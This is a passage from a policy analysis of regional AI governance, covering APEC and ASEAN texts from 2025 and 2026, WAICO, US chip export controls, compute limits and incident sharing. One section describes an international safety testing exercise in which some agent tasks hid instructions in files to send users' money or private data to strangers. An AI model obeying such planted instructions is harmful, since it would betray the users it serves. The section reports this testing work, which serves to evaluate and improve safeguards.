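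The leaders' English texts hardly use the term "AI". In the employment statement and the Outlook's section on innovation, it appears only in the name of the 2025 Initiative. Elsewhere the leaders wrote of "digital and emerging technologies". The complete Chinese version of the Outlook, Xinhua's *聚焦APEC丨2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026), names AI in the sentence on misuse, as the ministers' English statement did in July. The difference may be only a matter of translation, or negotiators may have changed the English wording late.

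### Counting the promises

The table sorts the sentences in four texts into three groups. Commitments are sentences in which members state what they will do or support, including the actions listed in the Initiative. Encouragements urge governments, companies or committees to act. Descriptions include statements of fact, praise and thanks.

| Text | Commitments | Encouragements | Descriptions | Total |
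|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Initiative, November 2025 | 16 | 13 | 15 | 44 |
| Chengdu forum statement, July 24, 2026 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 17 |
| Shenzhen Outlook, section on innovation | 7 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Shenzhen statement on employment | 11 | 3 | 3 | 17 |

A few sentences could fit in more than one group, so the counts are approximate. By this generous definition, 39 of the 93 sentences are commitments, but most would be very hard to break. The leaders promised to "protect the rights of workers" without saying which rights or how. They also promised to keep investing in infrastructure, which their governments and companies were doing anyway.

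Only five of the 39 commitments tie a definite task to a named APEC committee or report. All five concern follow-up, such as holding a discussion or writing a progress report. None of the 39 contains a numerical target like the tariff limit in APEC's promise on environmental goods.

Members promised more on jobs than on security. Nearly two-thirds of the sentences in the employment statement are commitments, compared with less than a third in the Chengdu forum statement. In the forum statement's section on secure development and deployment, members encourage AI development "that prioritizes security" and the exchange of best practices, but they commit only to work on easing cross-border data flows.

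Even that may have been a sensitive subject. In the same week, a separate APEC roundtable on data ended with a chair's statement (APEC, 2026). A chair can issue such a statement without every member endorsing each line, though this does not prove that members disagreed.

### What the texts leave out

| Subject | AI Initiative, 2025 | Chengdu forum, July 2026 | Shenzhen leaders' texts, November 2026 |
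|---|---|---|---|
| Wider use of AI or digital technology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Skills and training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secure use or deployment | In general terms | In general terms | In general terms |
| Data flows across borders | No | Yes | Yes |
| Open-source models | No | Yes | No |
| Deliberate misuse | No | No | Yes |
| Limits on frontier development | No | No | No |
| Testing before release | No | No | No |
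| Incident reporting | No | No | No |
| A supervisor for developers | No | No | No |

The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the AI Initiative. The Chengdu forum statement does mention risks, and it comes closest to addressing testing when it encourages support for open-source projects with "strong security assurance through development and deployment". But it doesn't explain what would count as assurance or who would check. A government could support a project that only the developer had tested, or that no one had tested.

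The digital ministers used stronger language about fraud. In their July 23 statement (APEC, 2026), they expressed "deep concern" about online scams and called for members to exchange information about them. Scams are an easier subject for rivals because every country has victims and no government openly defends the scammers. A rule on frontier models would mainly affect American and Chinese companies, and each government would worry that the other's companies might ignore it.

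The Pacific Economic Cooperation Council (PECC), a network of officials, business people and academics that advises APEC, had made a specific case to APEC's senior officials for handling AI incidents together. In August 2026 it ran an exercise in Dalian in which about 40 participants played regional experts facing a fictional AI-enabled disruption to shipping and trade. PECC (2026) reported that information and decisions come too slowly when a region has no established channels for such a crisis. It also found large differences in the participants' ability to detect and assess an incident. PECC recommended arrangements for crisis communication and a clear understanding of whom to contact.

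The leaders met less than three months later, and neither of their two texts on technology provides for such a channel. Officials may have run out of time or left the idea for a later year. APEC's focus on economics is a weaker explanation, because the exercise was about trade, and the Outlook also covers corruption, illegal logging and marine waste.

China had called for more than the final texts contain. CCPIT's *China-APEC seek even tighter technology ties* (2026) reported that its industry minister, Li Lecheng, offered at the Chengdu ministerial to promote joint standards-setting and rulemaking. The ministers agreed only to encourage voluntary sharing of best practices on subjects including technical standards. They also acknowledged members' "different approaches" to AI policy, echoing a clause in the 2025 Initiative. That clause allows the United States to oppose regulation and China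 to regulate heavily while both remain faithful to the text.

### The WTO wording that disappeared

APEC does not publish its drafts, so it is hard to know what negotiators removed from the AI texts. Changes in the trade language are easier to trace, because the leaders issue a declaration almost every year and readers can compare them. Every declaration since 2021 had described the WTO as the core of a rules-based trading system. The Gyeongju declaration omitted the phrase, and Manila Bulletin's *APEC leaders launch AI for all vision* (2025) linked the change to growing differences among members.

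President Trump had left South Korea before the summit began, but analysts still saw Washington's views reflected in the result, according to Business Recorder (2025). One of them, the trade scholar Heo Yoon, also thought the other members recognized to some extent that a WTO-based trading order would be difficult to restore. The omission may therefore reflect both American opposition and other governments' judgment that the phrase was no longer worth defending.

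In May 2026, APEC's trade ministers agreed on a joint message about reforming the WTO, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in The Star's *APEC ministers' meeting seeks broadest common ground on economic, trade cooperation* (2026). A government unhappy with the WTO can accept a call for reform more easily than an endorsement. *(Update) APEC Leaders Omit WTO Role in Declaration for 2nd Straight Year* (2026) reported that the leaders again omitted the WTO's role that November. The complete Chinese text of the Outlook does not mention the WTO.

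The phrase had created no legal duty, and members could have kept it and gone on ignoring WTO rules. They dropped it anyway, which shows that governments care about the wording of non-binding texts and makes the gaps in the AI documents more informative. A sentence encouraging voluntary tests of powerful models would have placed almost no legal obligation on the United States and China, so its absence suggests either that someone objected to the principle or that no government thought it worth proposing.

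### Who pays and who checks

The AI Initiative creates no common fund. Its most concrete project is an Asia-Pacific AI Center for training and sharing information, which South Korea will pay for and run independently. The other leaders only acknowledged South Korea's decision. APEC's own budget is too small to add much.

APEC's digital economy and telecommunications committees will review progress on the Initiative at a joint meeting each year and hold a final review in 2030. The digital economy committee will include the results in its annual report to senior officials. Members will supply information about their own activities. The Initiative does not provide for outside assessors, and the readiness reviews it encourages are voluntary.

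The 2026 texts also rely on discussion and reporting for follow-up. The Chengdu forum committed members to discussing AI at the digital committee's plenary meetings. The leaders made APEC's working group on human resources responsible for the employment statement, and progress is to appear in another annual report. A member that did nothing would have little to report but would face no penalty. The same was true of the Bogor Goals, although outsiders could compare members' tariffs. They will find it much harder to tell whether a government has fostered "responsible" adoption of AI.

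### China's new organization

China has also been building its own AI institution outside APEC. President Xi Jinping proposed a global AI body at the Gyeongju summit (Stan, 2026, *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China's Chen Xu says*). On July 16, 2026, a week before the Chengdu meetings, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it as the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It will be an independent intergovernmental organization headquartered in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

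WAICO's founders include at least three APEC members (China, Russia and Indonesia) and Laos, which belongs to ASEAN but not to APEC. Most of the other founders are in Asia and Africa, and the United States is not a founder. Indonesia's government described WAICO's field as civilian AI, according to MLex's *Indonesia joins global AI cooperation organization as founding member* (2026).

WAICO's stated aims, to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, are broad enough for almost any government to support. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that Xi presented it as an answer to the wishes of developing countries. The day after the signing, Xi promised 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). This is a modest inducement,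 but it is more specific than anything in APEC's AI texts.

None of APEC's 2026 texts on AI mentions WAICO, although China, the host, would presumably have welcomed an endorsement. Either China did not ask for one or another member would not accept it. China could choose the theme and oversee the drafting, but it needed every other member's consent. Before the summit, a Chinese official said a "Shenzhen Declaration" would be its most important result, Shenzhen Government Online reported. China published the document as an "Outlook" instead, though APEC (2026) lists it as a declaration on its website.

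### American chip controls in the same week

On November 16, 2026, two days before the Shenzhen summit opened, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips. China cannot legally buy the most advanced American chips, but Chinese companies had been renting computing power from overseas data centers that could buy them. Overseas data centers serving companies from China, Russia and certain other countries must now identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*).

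The rule also requires extra licenses for chip sales to Brazil and four countries that belong to both ASEAN and APEC: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. American officials think chips sold to these five countries are more likely than normal to be diverted to unauthorized buyers. *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* (Wang, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary has wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards.

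The Commerce rule restricting AI chip sales abroad directly affects at least six APEC members, including China and Russia, and none of them could veto it. It took effect immediately, on the day Trump left for Asia, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) calls it an interim final rule.

The chip rule does not contradict anything the United States accepted in APEC. In the Outlook, leaders recognized only "the importance of transparency" about measures that affect trade. In July, ministers had encouraged members to share AI knowledge and technology voluntarily and "on mutually acceptable terms", which leaves the United States free to refuse. In Shenzhen, the United States could therefore endorse wider access to AI while restricting access to the chips needed to train it.

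The chip controls also show that when the United States considers an AI problem serious, it is prepared to impose binding, fairly precise rules and have a national agency enforce them. An APEC promise to restrict the same chips would have needed China's agreement, which China would never have given.

### A shared text between rivals, or an agreement to avoid the subject

On November 17 Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired APEC's senior officials, said that members had reached an important consensus on AI, but gave no details. In *Shenzhen APEC*, Singh (2026) gives credit for the fact that all 21 members took part in the summit and adopted a common document, but considers the summit a hosting success rather than a breakthrough. The American delegation agreed to AI texts negotiated under a Chinese chair while the two countries were competing over chips, although it could have refused.

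The meetings may be more valuable than the texts. American and Chinese officials will have a reason to discuss AI at least once a year until 2030, along with officials from countries that mostly buy the technology. If an AI-enabled attack disrupted ports around the Pacific, it would help if some of the officials handling the response already knew one another. The July statements also give members agreed language on scams, misuse and security, which could save time if they later wanted to negotiate a more exact agreement.

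Zhu (2026), in *Takeaways from the 2026 APEC Shenzhen Summit*, is more skeptical, seeing more ceremony than substance and expecting competition over technology to continue despite better relations. The summit's most prominent event supports this view. Trump, Xi and President Putin of Russia met together for the first time in Shenzhen and issued a four-point declaration. According to Singh, it covered UN reform, oil supplies, the immunity of officials and the principle that nuclear war must never be fought. AI was not among them, even though the leaders of the two countries that dominate the technology were both present.

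The skeptics have the stronger case on effectiveness. The United States and China already wanted their companies to adopt AI and their workers to learn to use it. The APEC texts give neither government a new reason to slow a dangerous project, examine a model or warn the other about an accident. Smaller members may gain from the training, but most of the money for it will come from individual governments that could have funded it without APEC.

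The United States and China may still agree on more. The ozone treaties grew out of a vague convention, though it was legally binding. APEC's AI texts have so far covered more subjects without becoming firmer. Data flows and misuse were added in 2026. Support for open-source models appeared in July of that year but was gone from the leaders' texts by November.

When Vietnam hosts APEC in 2027, members could follow PECC's advice by listing an official in each economy whom the others can call about an AI incident. The list would not require the United States or China to reveal anything about its models or limit its companies, and outsiders could easily check whether it existed.

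## Which AI risks these bodies could handle

A contact list for AI incidents would suit APEC because it would require almost nothing of members. Managing most AI risks would require more. ASEAN and APEC's records on smoke, currency crises, tariffs and personal data give some idea of how much more these bodies could manage.

| Case | Type of problem | Legal force | Precision | Who could enforce | Side payments | Result |
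|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haze treaty | Harm from one state to others | Binding | Low | No outside body | Some foreign aid | Better forecasts, but severe fires in 2015 and 2026 |
| Chiang Mai currency pool | Mutual insurance | A contract with ways to avoid paying | High | No outside body | Cheap cover for poorer members | No loans in 16 years |
| Payment links | Common standard | Agreements between central banks | High | The central banks | None | Nearly 38 million uses in 2025 |
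| Bogor Goals | Mutual restraint | None | Low | Nobody | None | Tariffs fell, but APEC's effect is unclear |
| Sector plan of 1997–98 | Mutual restraint | None | High | Nobody | Gains in some sectors to offset losses in others | Collapsed |
| Information technology tariffs | Mutual restraint with shared gains | Binding through the WTO | High | WTO panels | None | Participants removed the tariffs |
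| Environmental goods | Mutual restraint at low cost | None | High | Nobody | None | 19 of 21 members met the target |
| Privacy certification | Common standard | Voluntary for states, enforceable against certified companies | Fairly high | National regulators | Grants for some companies | 75 companies in APEC's directory |

Governments changed their behavior most clearly on payment links and information technology tariffs, and slightly on environmental goods. In all three cases, they gained directly from cooperating or gave up little, and their promises were precise enough for others to check. Neither precision nor legal force was enough alone. The sector plan had exact targets for fish but collapsed when Japan decided it would lose too much, and the haze treaty is binding on Indonesia but has not prevented severe fires. Side payments show no clear pattern, since the most generous ones support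 a currency pool that nobody has used.

Eight cases cannot prove that any of these features caused the results. Several features change at once between cases, and the results are measured in different units, such as number of payments and area of burned land. Precise promises may also be a sign of willingness rather than a cause of success, because governments find it easier to be exact about things they already intend to do. The comparison is still useful for spotting AI risks that closely resemble an earlier success or failure.

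| AI risk | Type of problem | Who holds the means of control | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differing test methods | Common standard | Testing institutes and developers | Payment links |
| Slow sharing of incidents and threats | Mutual exchange, with a temptation to stay silent | Companies, banks, hospitals and national cyber agencies | Haze monitoring |
| Cross-border scams, deepfakes and AI-aided cyberattacks | Weakest link | Police, banks, phone companies and online platforms | Haze fires |
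| Release of powerful open-weight models | Weakest link | The developer and its home government, until release | Sector plan |
| Catastrophic misuse or loss of control of frontier systems | Mutual restraint and weakest link | Frontier developers, the United States, China and chip suppliers | None of the eight |
| Racing between leading states | Mutual restraint | The United States and China | Sector plan |

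### Agreeing on how to test models

Two governments that use different tests can reach different conclusions about the same AI model. Both benefit from a shared method and have little to gain by secretly departing from it, so their incentives resemble those of countries that share a payment link.

The most direct evidence on this kind of cooperation comes from a network of government AI institutes founded in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of the ten belong to APEC, but only Singapore is in ASEAN. After a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, the network dropped "safety" from its name and the UK became its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI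 Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

Members have run three joint testing exercises, the first in November 2024. The second, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third, announced in July 2025, tested AI agents, which can plan, use software tools and carry out tasks. Nine members took part, but the United States did not. The UK led the work on cybersecurity, and Singapore led on fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

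*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Singapore's part, in which the institutes took 156 tasks, mostly from public collections, adapted them for agents and translated them from English into eight other languages. Some tasks asked for something plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests, but a file the agent had to open contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or private data to a stranger. Others were vague requests that could cause an accident, such as sending information to the wrong one of two people with the same name.

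Singapore ran the tasks on two AI models with its Moonshot testing software and gave the other institutes a guide for marking the results. Each institute marked between one and three languages. Two other AI models marked the same results, so the institutes could compare machine judgments with human ones. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, while France and South Korea ran their own variations. Dividing the work this way let members with less computing power contribute what they knew best.

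The larger, closed-weight model passed about 46 percent of the tasks on average, and the smaller, open-weight model passed about 23 percent. Not every failure involved harm, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or, on vague tasks, if it could not get its tools to work. In English, about 30 percent of the harmless tasks failed because of such tool problems. Each result came from a single run, so small differences between languages mean little.

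The findings about AI judges are more useful to poorer governments. The better of the two judges disagreed with human markers on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. Both were usually too lenient, and disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A government with few specialists has the most reason to use an AI judge, but its marks may be least reliable in languages that developers have neglected.

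In July 2026, about 20 months after its founding, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first agreed guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance explains how to choose, run and debug tests that software can mark. It excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous, and tests of how a model tends to behave, all of which governments would need to judge a catastrophic risk. It also leaves most questions about agents for later, although members had tested agents together a year earlier. The network plans to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

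The exercises show that states with very unequal AI capacity can cooperate on measurement without a treaty. They are much weaker evidence that these states can cooperate on restraint. Seah and colleagues did not name the models and stressed that the purpose was to improve test methods rather than to judge particular systems. No developer had to change anything. China, which has the second-largest group of frontier developers, does not belong to the network. Even governments that want a common standard would each prefer their own. The United States helped develop the guidance, but its standards agency, NIST (2026), said its AI center would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

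ASEAN could extend testing to more languages. The third exercise did not cover Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese, Khmer or Lao. People in Southeast Asia speak more than 1,000 languages, and Roupakia and colleagues note that many of them are underrepresented in the data used to train AI systems. ASEAN's planned safety network could ask each member to translate the test tasks into its own language and mark the results, while Singapore ran the software. Willing members need not wait for the rest, as South Korea and Singapore showed when they jointly tested whether AI agents leak data in a realistic workplace (BABL AI's *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage*).

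### Warning one another

The number of recorded AI incidents worldwide rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, according to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report led jointly by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge. Some of the increase may reflect closer attention to AI rather than more harm. Either way, governments have more recorded incidents to share information about than they did when ASEAN and APEC began writing about AI.

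Haze monitoring is the closest case, but satellites can detect a fire whether or not Indonesia reports it. An AI incident often stays hidden unless the bank or hospital involved admits to it. Suppose each of ASEAN's eleven members has one incident a year, and a member that reports its incident loses 2 points through embarrassment but gives each of the other ten members 1 point. If everyone reports, each gains 8 points (10 − 2). A member that stays silent while the others report gains 10, so each is tempted to stay silent, but if all do, nobody gains anything.

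Members could reduce the temptation to stay silent by sending warnings only to governments that also report. A member that stayed silent would then save 2 but lose 10. The rule would not require a court, but ASEAN would have to adopt it by consensus. Members would also have to accept an honest report of no known incidents, or they would punish governments with too few trained staff to notice incidents.

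Some details are dangerous to share. Canada's AI safety institute recommends that evaluators be open about their methods but withhold sensitive material on cyberattacks or on chemical and biological weapons, as UK AISI explains. This matters especially in APEC, where an exact description of a software flaw would reach the United States, China and Russia at the same time. APEC members might agree to report what happened, whom it affected and how to respond, without explaining how to repeat the attack. Smaller groups whose members trust one another could share more.

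### Scams and cyberattacks

A criminal in one country can use AI to imitate a voice, persuade a victim in a second to send money, and collect it in a third. If criminals move to wherever the police are weakest, every member's safety depends partly on the member least able or willing to stop them. As with haze, the state where the harm originates may bear little of the loss, and its neighbors cannot send in their own police without permission.

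Governments can nevertheless protect their own people from scams more easily than from smoke, because they regulate the banks, phone companies and websites that a scammer must use to reach a victim. Much of the defense against cyberattacks is also national. The World Internet Conference cites an EU count of 11,079 attacks in the year to June 2024, of which 322, or about 3 percent, affected more than one EU country. The 322 would not include an attack from abroad on a single country.

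Governments cannot rely on AI models to refuse to help criminals. In Singapore's exercise, the two agents passed only about 35 percent of the fraud tasks. Newer models may do better, but a criminal can choose the available model with the weakest safeguards.

The region's payment links may help enforce rules against scams better than a declaration would. Instant transfers help thieves move stolen money, but central banks decide which institutions may use the links. Two linked countries could require banks to hold suspicious transfers for a few hours and could suspend a bank that repeatedly failed to do so. The rule would be precise, and banks would have a reason to follow it because they value access to the links. Criminals could switch to cash or cryptocurrency, so the rule would reduce the problem without ending it.

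ASEAN could pay for training and equipment for police in its poorest members, but this would achieve little where the people who profit from the crime influence the local authorities. ASEAN cannot fix that, just as it cannot make Indonesian officials act against companies that burn land.

### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers produced by training, so anyone with suitable computers can run and change the model. The developer or its home government can hold the model back before release, but nobody can recall every copy afterward.

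A limit on such releases is an extreme weakest-link problem. If twenty APEC members hold back a dangerous model and a developer in the twenty-first publishes an equally capable one, the others' restraint only delays public access to such a model, though the delay could give banks and software companies time to fix flaws it might exploit. Japan's refusal was enough to block the deal in the sector plan, but a refusal on open-weight models would also undo much of what the other members had done.

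Consensus on a limit is also unlikely because governments that buy AI from abroad can benefit from free models. Local developers can adapt these models to their own languages and run them without depending on a foreign company's servers. APEC's forum in Chengdu encouraged support for open-source projects in July 2026. A proposal to restrict free models would meet opposition from states that use them as well as from those that build them.

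ASEAN and APEC could do more after a model is released, because testers need no permission to examine a model they can download. In the third joint exercise, South Korea compared six open-weight models. Larger versions generally behaved more safely than smaller ones, although one large model did worse on fraud, and Seah and colleagues could not explain why. Publishing results like these through a regional network could help ministries avoid the least safe models, but it could also help criminals find them.

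### Frontier systems and the chips behind them

The most capable AI systems might cause a catastrophe if someone uses one to carry out a devastating attack or if developers lose control of one. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose preventing developers from training dangerous systems. Their plan would need rules on how much computing power a developer may use, enforcement to stop violations, and inspections to find cheating. They advocate a pause and argue that it could collapse if any of the three were missing. They concede that some of the necessary hardware controls are not ready.

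ASEAN and APEC could write such rules, but they have no inspectors and no power to stop a company from training a model. None of their eight earlier cases comes close to what the plan requires. Al Ramiah and colleagues look instead to the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, which have international inspectors.

Southeast Asian states have some influence over the supply of chips, but less than the number of data centers they host might suggest. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) distinguish between countries where AI work takes place and countries where the companies doing it have their headquarters. Vietnam, for example, hosts four of the supply-chain positions they track, but Vietnamese companies hold only one. They add that neither hosting the work nor being home to the company is enough on its own to give a government control.

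In October 2026 Malaysian authorities seized $12.2 million worth of AI servers falsely declared as electrical components (Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026)). That is about 0.4 percent of the roughly $3 billion in chips that may have reached China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. Soon afterward the trade minister asked the United States which companies were importing advanced Nvidia chips. Malaysia lacked proper records of these customers and could not enforce Washington's rules without them, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

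American export controls are binding and fairly precise, and a powerful government enforces them, but smugglers still evade them. According to one estimate in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A voluntary regional promise would probably be easier to evade.

ASEAN members could help close the gaps by using the same customs categories for AI servers and sharing records of who buys them. This would cost little, and compliance would be easy to check. But members would also be enforcing American policy against China, and any member that valued its ties with China could block the plan. Malaysia introduced its own permit rule under American pressure, without waiting for ASEAN.

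Any limit on computing power would also need frequent revision. Developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computing power, so a fixed limit becomes too loose. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest an expert panel that could change the limit quickly, and note that the European Commission can update the threshold in the EU's AI Act without the approval of the full parliament. ASEAN+3 similarly requires consensus on the size of its currency pool but only a two-thirds vote for a loan. Members could adopt a limit on AI by consensus and make later changes by vote, if they were willing to risk being outvoted.

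### How much frontier AI each body could cover

The table shows each body's estimated coverage if it adopted a limit on frontier AI and every member fully complied. It includes three measures of the risky activity.

| Measure of activity | Share of the United States and China together | APEC coverage | ASEAN coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of AI computing power added since 2022 | About 82% | At least 82% | Well under 18% |
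| Ownership of AI computing power at the end of 2025 | At least 76% | At least 76% | Well under 24% |
| Estimated computing power used to train frontier models | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Close to zero |

The location figures come from Epoch AI. The ownership figures combine its estimate that five American companies held 71 percent with the figure for Chinese companies in its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which is just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips. The third row, from Poleg's chart, is the best measure for frontier risks because most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier developers, as Epoch AI points out. The upper limits for ASEAN are far too high because it shares the remainder with Europe, India, the Gulf states, Japan and others.

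Full compliance is also generous. Suppose the United States and China each complied at a rate of 50 percent. By the location measure, they would contribute

(0.72 × 0.5) + (0.10 × 0.5) = 0.41

or 41 percent. If the United States stayed out and every other APEC member complied fully, coverage would be below 28 percent. If only China stayed out, it would still be at least 72 percent, but this could be little comfort if one reckless project were enough to cause a catastrophe.

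The American share of computing power is growing. The United States received 78 percent of the computing power added in the first half of 2026, compared with 72 percent since 2022 (何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). An agreement without the United States would therefore cover a smaller share of computing power each year, whatever China did. China's share depends more on what is counted, because many of its chips are less powerful. It has about 18 percent of the chips but only about 10 percent of the computing power.

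ASEAN covers much more of the risky activity when that activity is using AI rather than developing it. If all eleven members required companies to label deepfakes, for instance, the rule could apply to nearly every AI service that companies legally sell in the region. It would not reach criminals who ignored it or people who ran a downloaded model at home.

### Racing between the United States and China

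If the two leading states each fear falling behind, both have reason to skip safety work that takes time. If they agreed to slow down, either could punish cheating by speeding up again, but it would first have to detect the cheating, which is harder with software than with pollution in the Great Lakes.

APEC's other 19 members would add little to such a deal. They could block a text, but they could not credibly threaten either power if it broke its promise. APEC likewise had no way to make Japan open its fish and forest markets under the sector plan.

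The two countries would also have to agree on how much computing power each may keep. By the location measure, the United States has received about seven times as much as China since 2022. A freeze would preserve that lead, so China would have reason to reject it. An equal limit at China's level would require the United States to give up about 86 percent of its computing power (62 ÷ 72). Neither is a plausible opening offer, and APEC has no method for finding a figure in between.

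They also disagree on whether chip controls are a remedy or part of the problem. The World Internet Conference blames export controls and "zero-sum" thinking for leaving less room to cooperate on safety, and wants the United Nations at the center of a global system. Washington is moving the other way. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) said in early December that the United States had begun to escalate and that more legislation was coming.

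Unlike the United Nations, APEC includes Taiwan, where TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Taiwanese officials could therefore join technical talks on tracking chips or measuring training runs. China could still veto any text from these talks, so APEC could realistically offer at most shared definitions for the United States and China to use if they later negotiated directly.

### Whether consensus is too slow

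The world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which means it doubles every seven months (Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). At that rate,

growth = 3.3^(months ÷ 12)

The table applies this formula to the time that several recent agreements took.

| Process | Legal form | Months | Growth in AI computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
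| From ASEAN's first AI guide to its expanded guide | Voluntary | About 12 | 3-fold |
| From the declaration of ASEAN's AI safety network to December 2026, with no opening announced | Voluntary | 13 | 4-fold |
| From the founding of the international testing network to its first guidance | Voluntary | 20 | 7-fold |
| From the start of talks on ASEAN's digital agreement to its signing | Binding | 38 | 44-fold |

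The last figure may be somewhat too high, because growth has slowed since a surge in 2023. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the whole stock of computing power would still have grown 18-fold during the talks on the digital agreement.

AI does not become more dangerous in proportion to computing power, and some rules stay useful for a long time. A duty to report serious incidents would make as much sense after a 44-fold increase in computing power as before it. Test methods become outdated much sooner. According to the testing network's guidance, a test stops being useful for comparing frontier models once they all score highly. A regional agreement that named a particular test could therefore be obsolete before it took effect.

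Defenders of soft law reply that voluntary texts are quicker to adopt and revise, and the table provides some evidence for this. ASEAN added advice on generative AI within about a year, and APEC's ministers extended its AI texts to data flows and open-source models less than nine months after the leaders adopted the first one. Neither change needed parliamentary approval. But action can lag well behind adoption. The safety network was announced in a single declaration and had not publicly opened 13 months later.

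Binding rules depend on the same reluctant governments, and ratification gives them another chance to delay. The ASEAN haze treaty could do little without Indonesia, the main source of the smoke, which took more than twelve years to ratify it. A binding AI treaty would have the same weakness if the United States or China declined to ratify it. Making a regional text binding would therefore not speed up coordination and could slow it down.

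Governments acting alone have been faster than either kind of regional agreement. The American chip rule of November 2026 took effect immediately, and Indonesia blocked Grok without consulting ASEAN. For urgent threats, a regional body would be most useful if members agreed in advance on whom to warn and what information to send, and each government then decided its own response.

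## What middle powers gain and what it costs them

South Korea, Malaysia and Singapore have put a lot of work into regional AI texts that require almost nothing of the United States or China. Through this work, they gain some influence over the agenda, access to training and a way to deal with both powers. A shared list of emergency contacts would help every member of ASEAN or APEC, so it does not explain why these three have done so much. The work takes up scarce staff time, and the resulting agreements give them no control over American and Chinese developers.

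### Which states count

Scholars disagree about what makes a state a middle power. They may look at its wealth and armed forces, its regional influence, its conduct in international organizations or how it describes itself. Writers on AI often use the term for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China.

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, instead define a middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or laws can affect how companies sell and use AI models. Kenya, Nigeria and Peru qualify. So do France and Canada, because the models of their developers Mistral AI and Cohere fall below the paper's frontier threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*,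 applies the term even to small states.

The definition of a middle power matters because the states have different strengths. South Korea makes memory chips that American companies need, while Peru has nothing comparable. The clearest middle powers in ASEAN and APEC are Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam have less AI capacity but can still influence rules, Indonesia mainly through its large market and Vietnam through its binding AI law.

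### Agendas and templates

South Korea hosted APEC in 2025, and the AI Initiative that leaders adopted there runs until 2030, so APEC's committees will keep discussing a Korean priority for five years after Korea's turn as host. Malaysia chaired ASEAN in the same year and won its neighbors' support for an AI safety network with a secretariat in Kuala Lumpur, though neither the network nor the APEC initiative has yet constrained an AI developer.

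Singapore has probably gained more by supplying the text itself. ASEAN based much of its first AI guide on Singapore's domestic framework, so companies already following it had little to change when they expanded in the region. Singapore's testing software was also used in part of an international exercise, which familiarized other governments with its methods. With about six million people, Singapore could hardly have spread its approach so widely through market size alone.

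### Training, information and bargaining

Members of the international testing network learned from their joint exercises where AI judges made mistakes, before other governments could read the results. Regional bodies also give outside donors a single place to offer help. ASEAN reported that its secretary-general and the US mission had discussed priorities for 2026, including AI and the region's digital agreement.

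There is less evidence of joint bargaining. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok within about a week, but each acted alone. Indonesia also negotiated its own trade agreement with the United States. That agreement requires it to consult Washington before joining digital trade pacts that could jeopardize American interests, according to *Indonesia's AI ambitions test US-China balancing act* (Yuniar, 2026).

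Even states that act together might change less than they hope. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over how developers respond to rules in a large market. One side holds that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write more safety documents for the strict market, which costs little. The other holds that some safety measures change the model itself, and that strict rules spread because making a separate version for each market costs too much. A group of ASEAN states would therefore gain more by demanding a change to a model's safeguards than by demanding another report.

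### Working with both Washington and Beijing

ASEAN and APEC allow a government to cooperate with China or the United States without rejecting the other. This has become more valuable as each power builds its own AI group. China has the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and the United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, chips, computing power and AI models.

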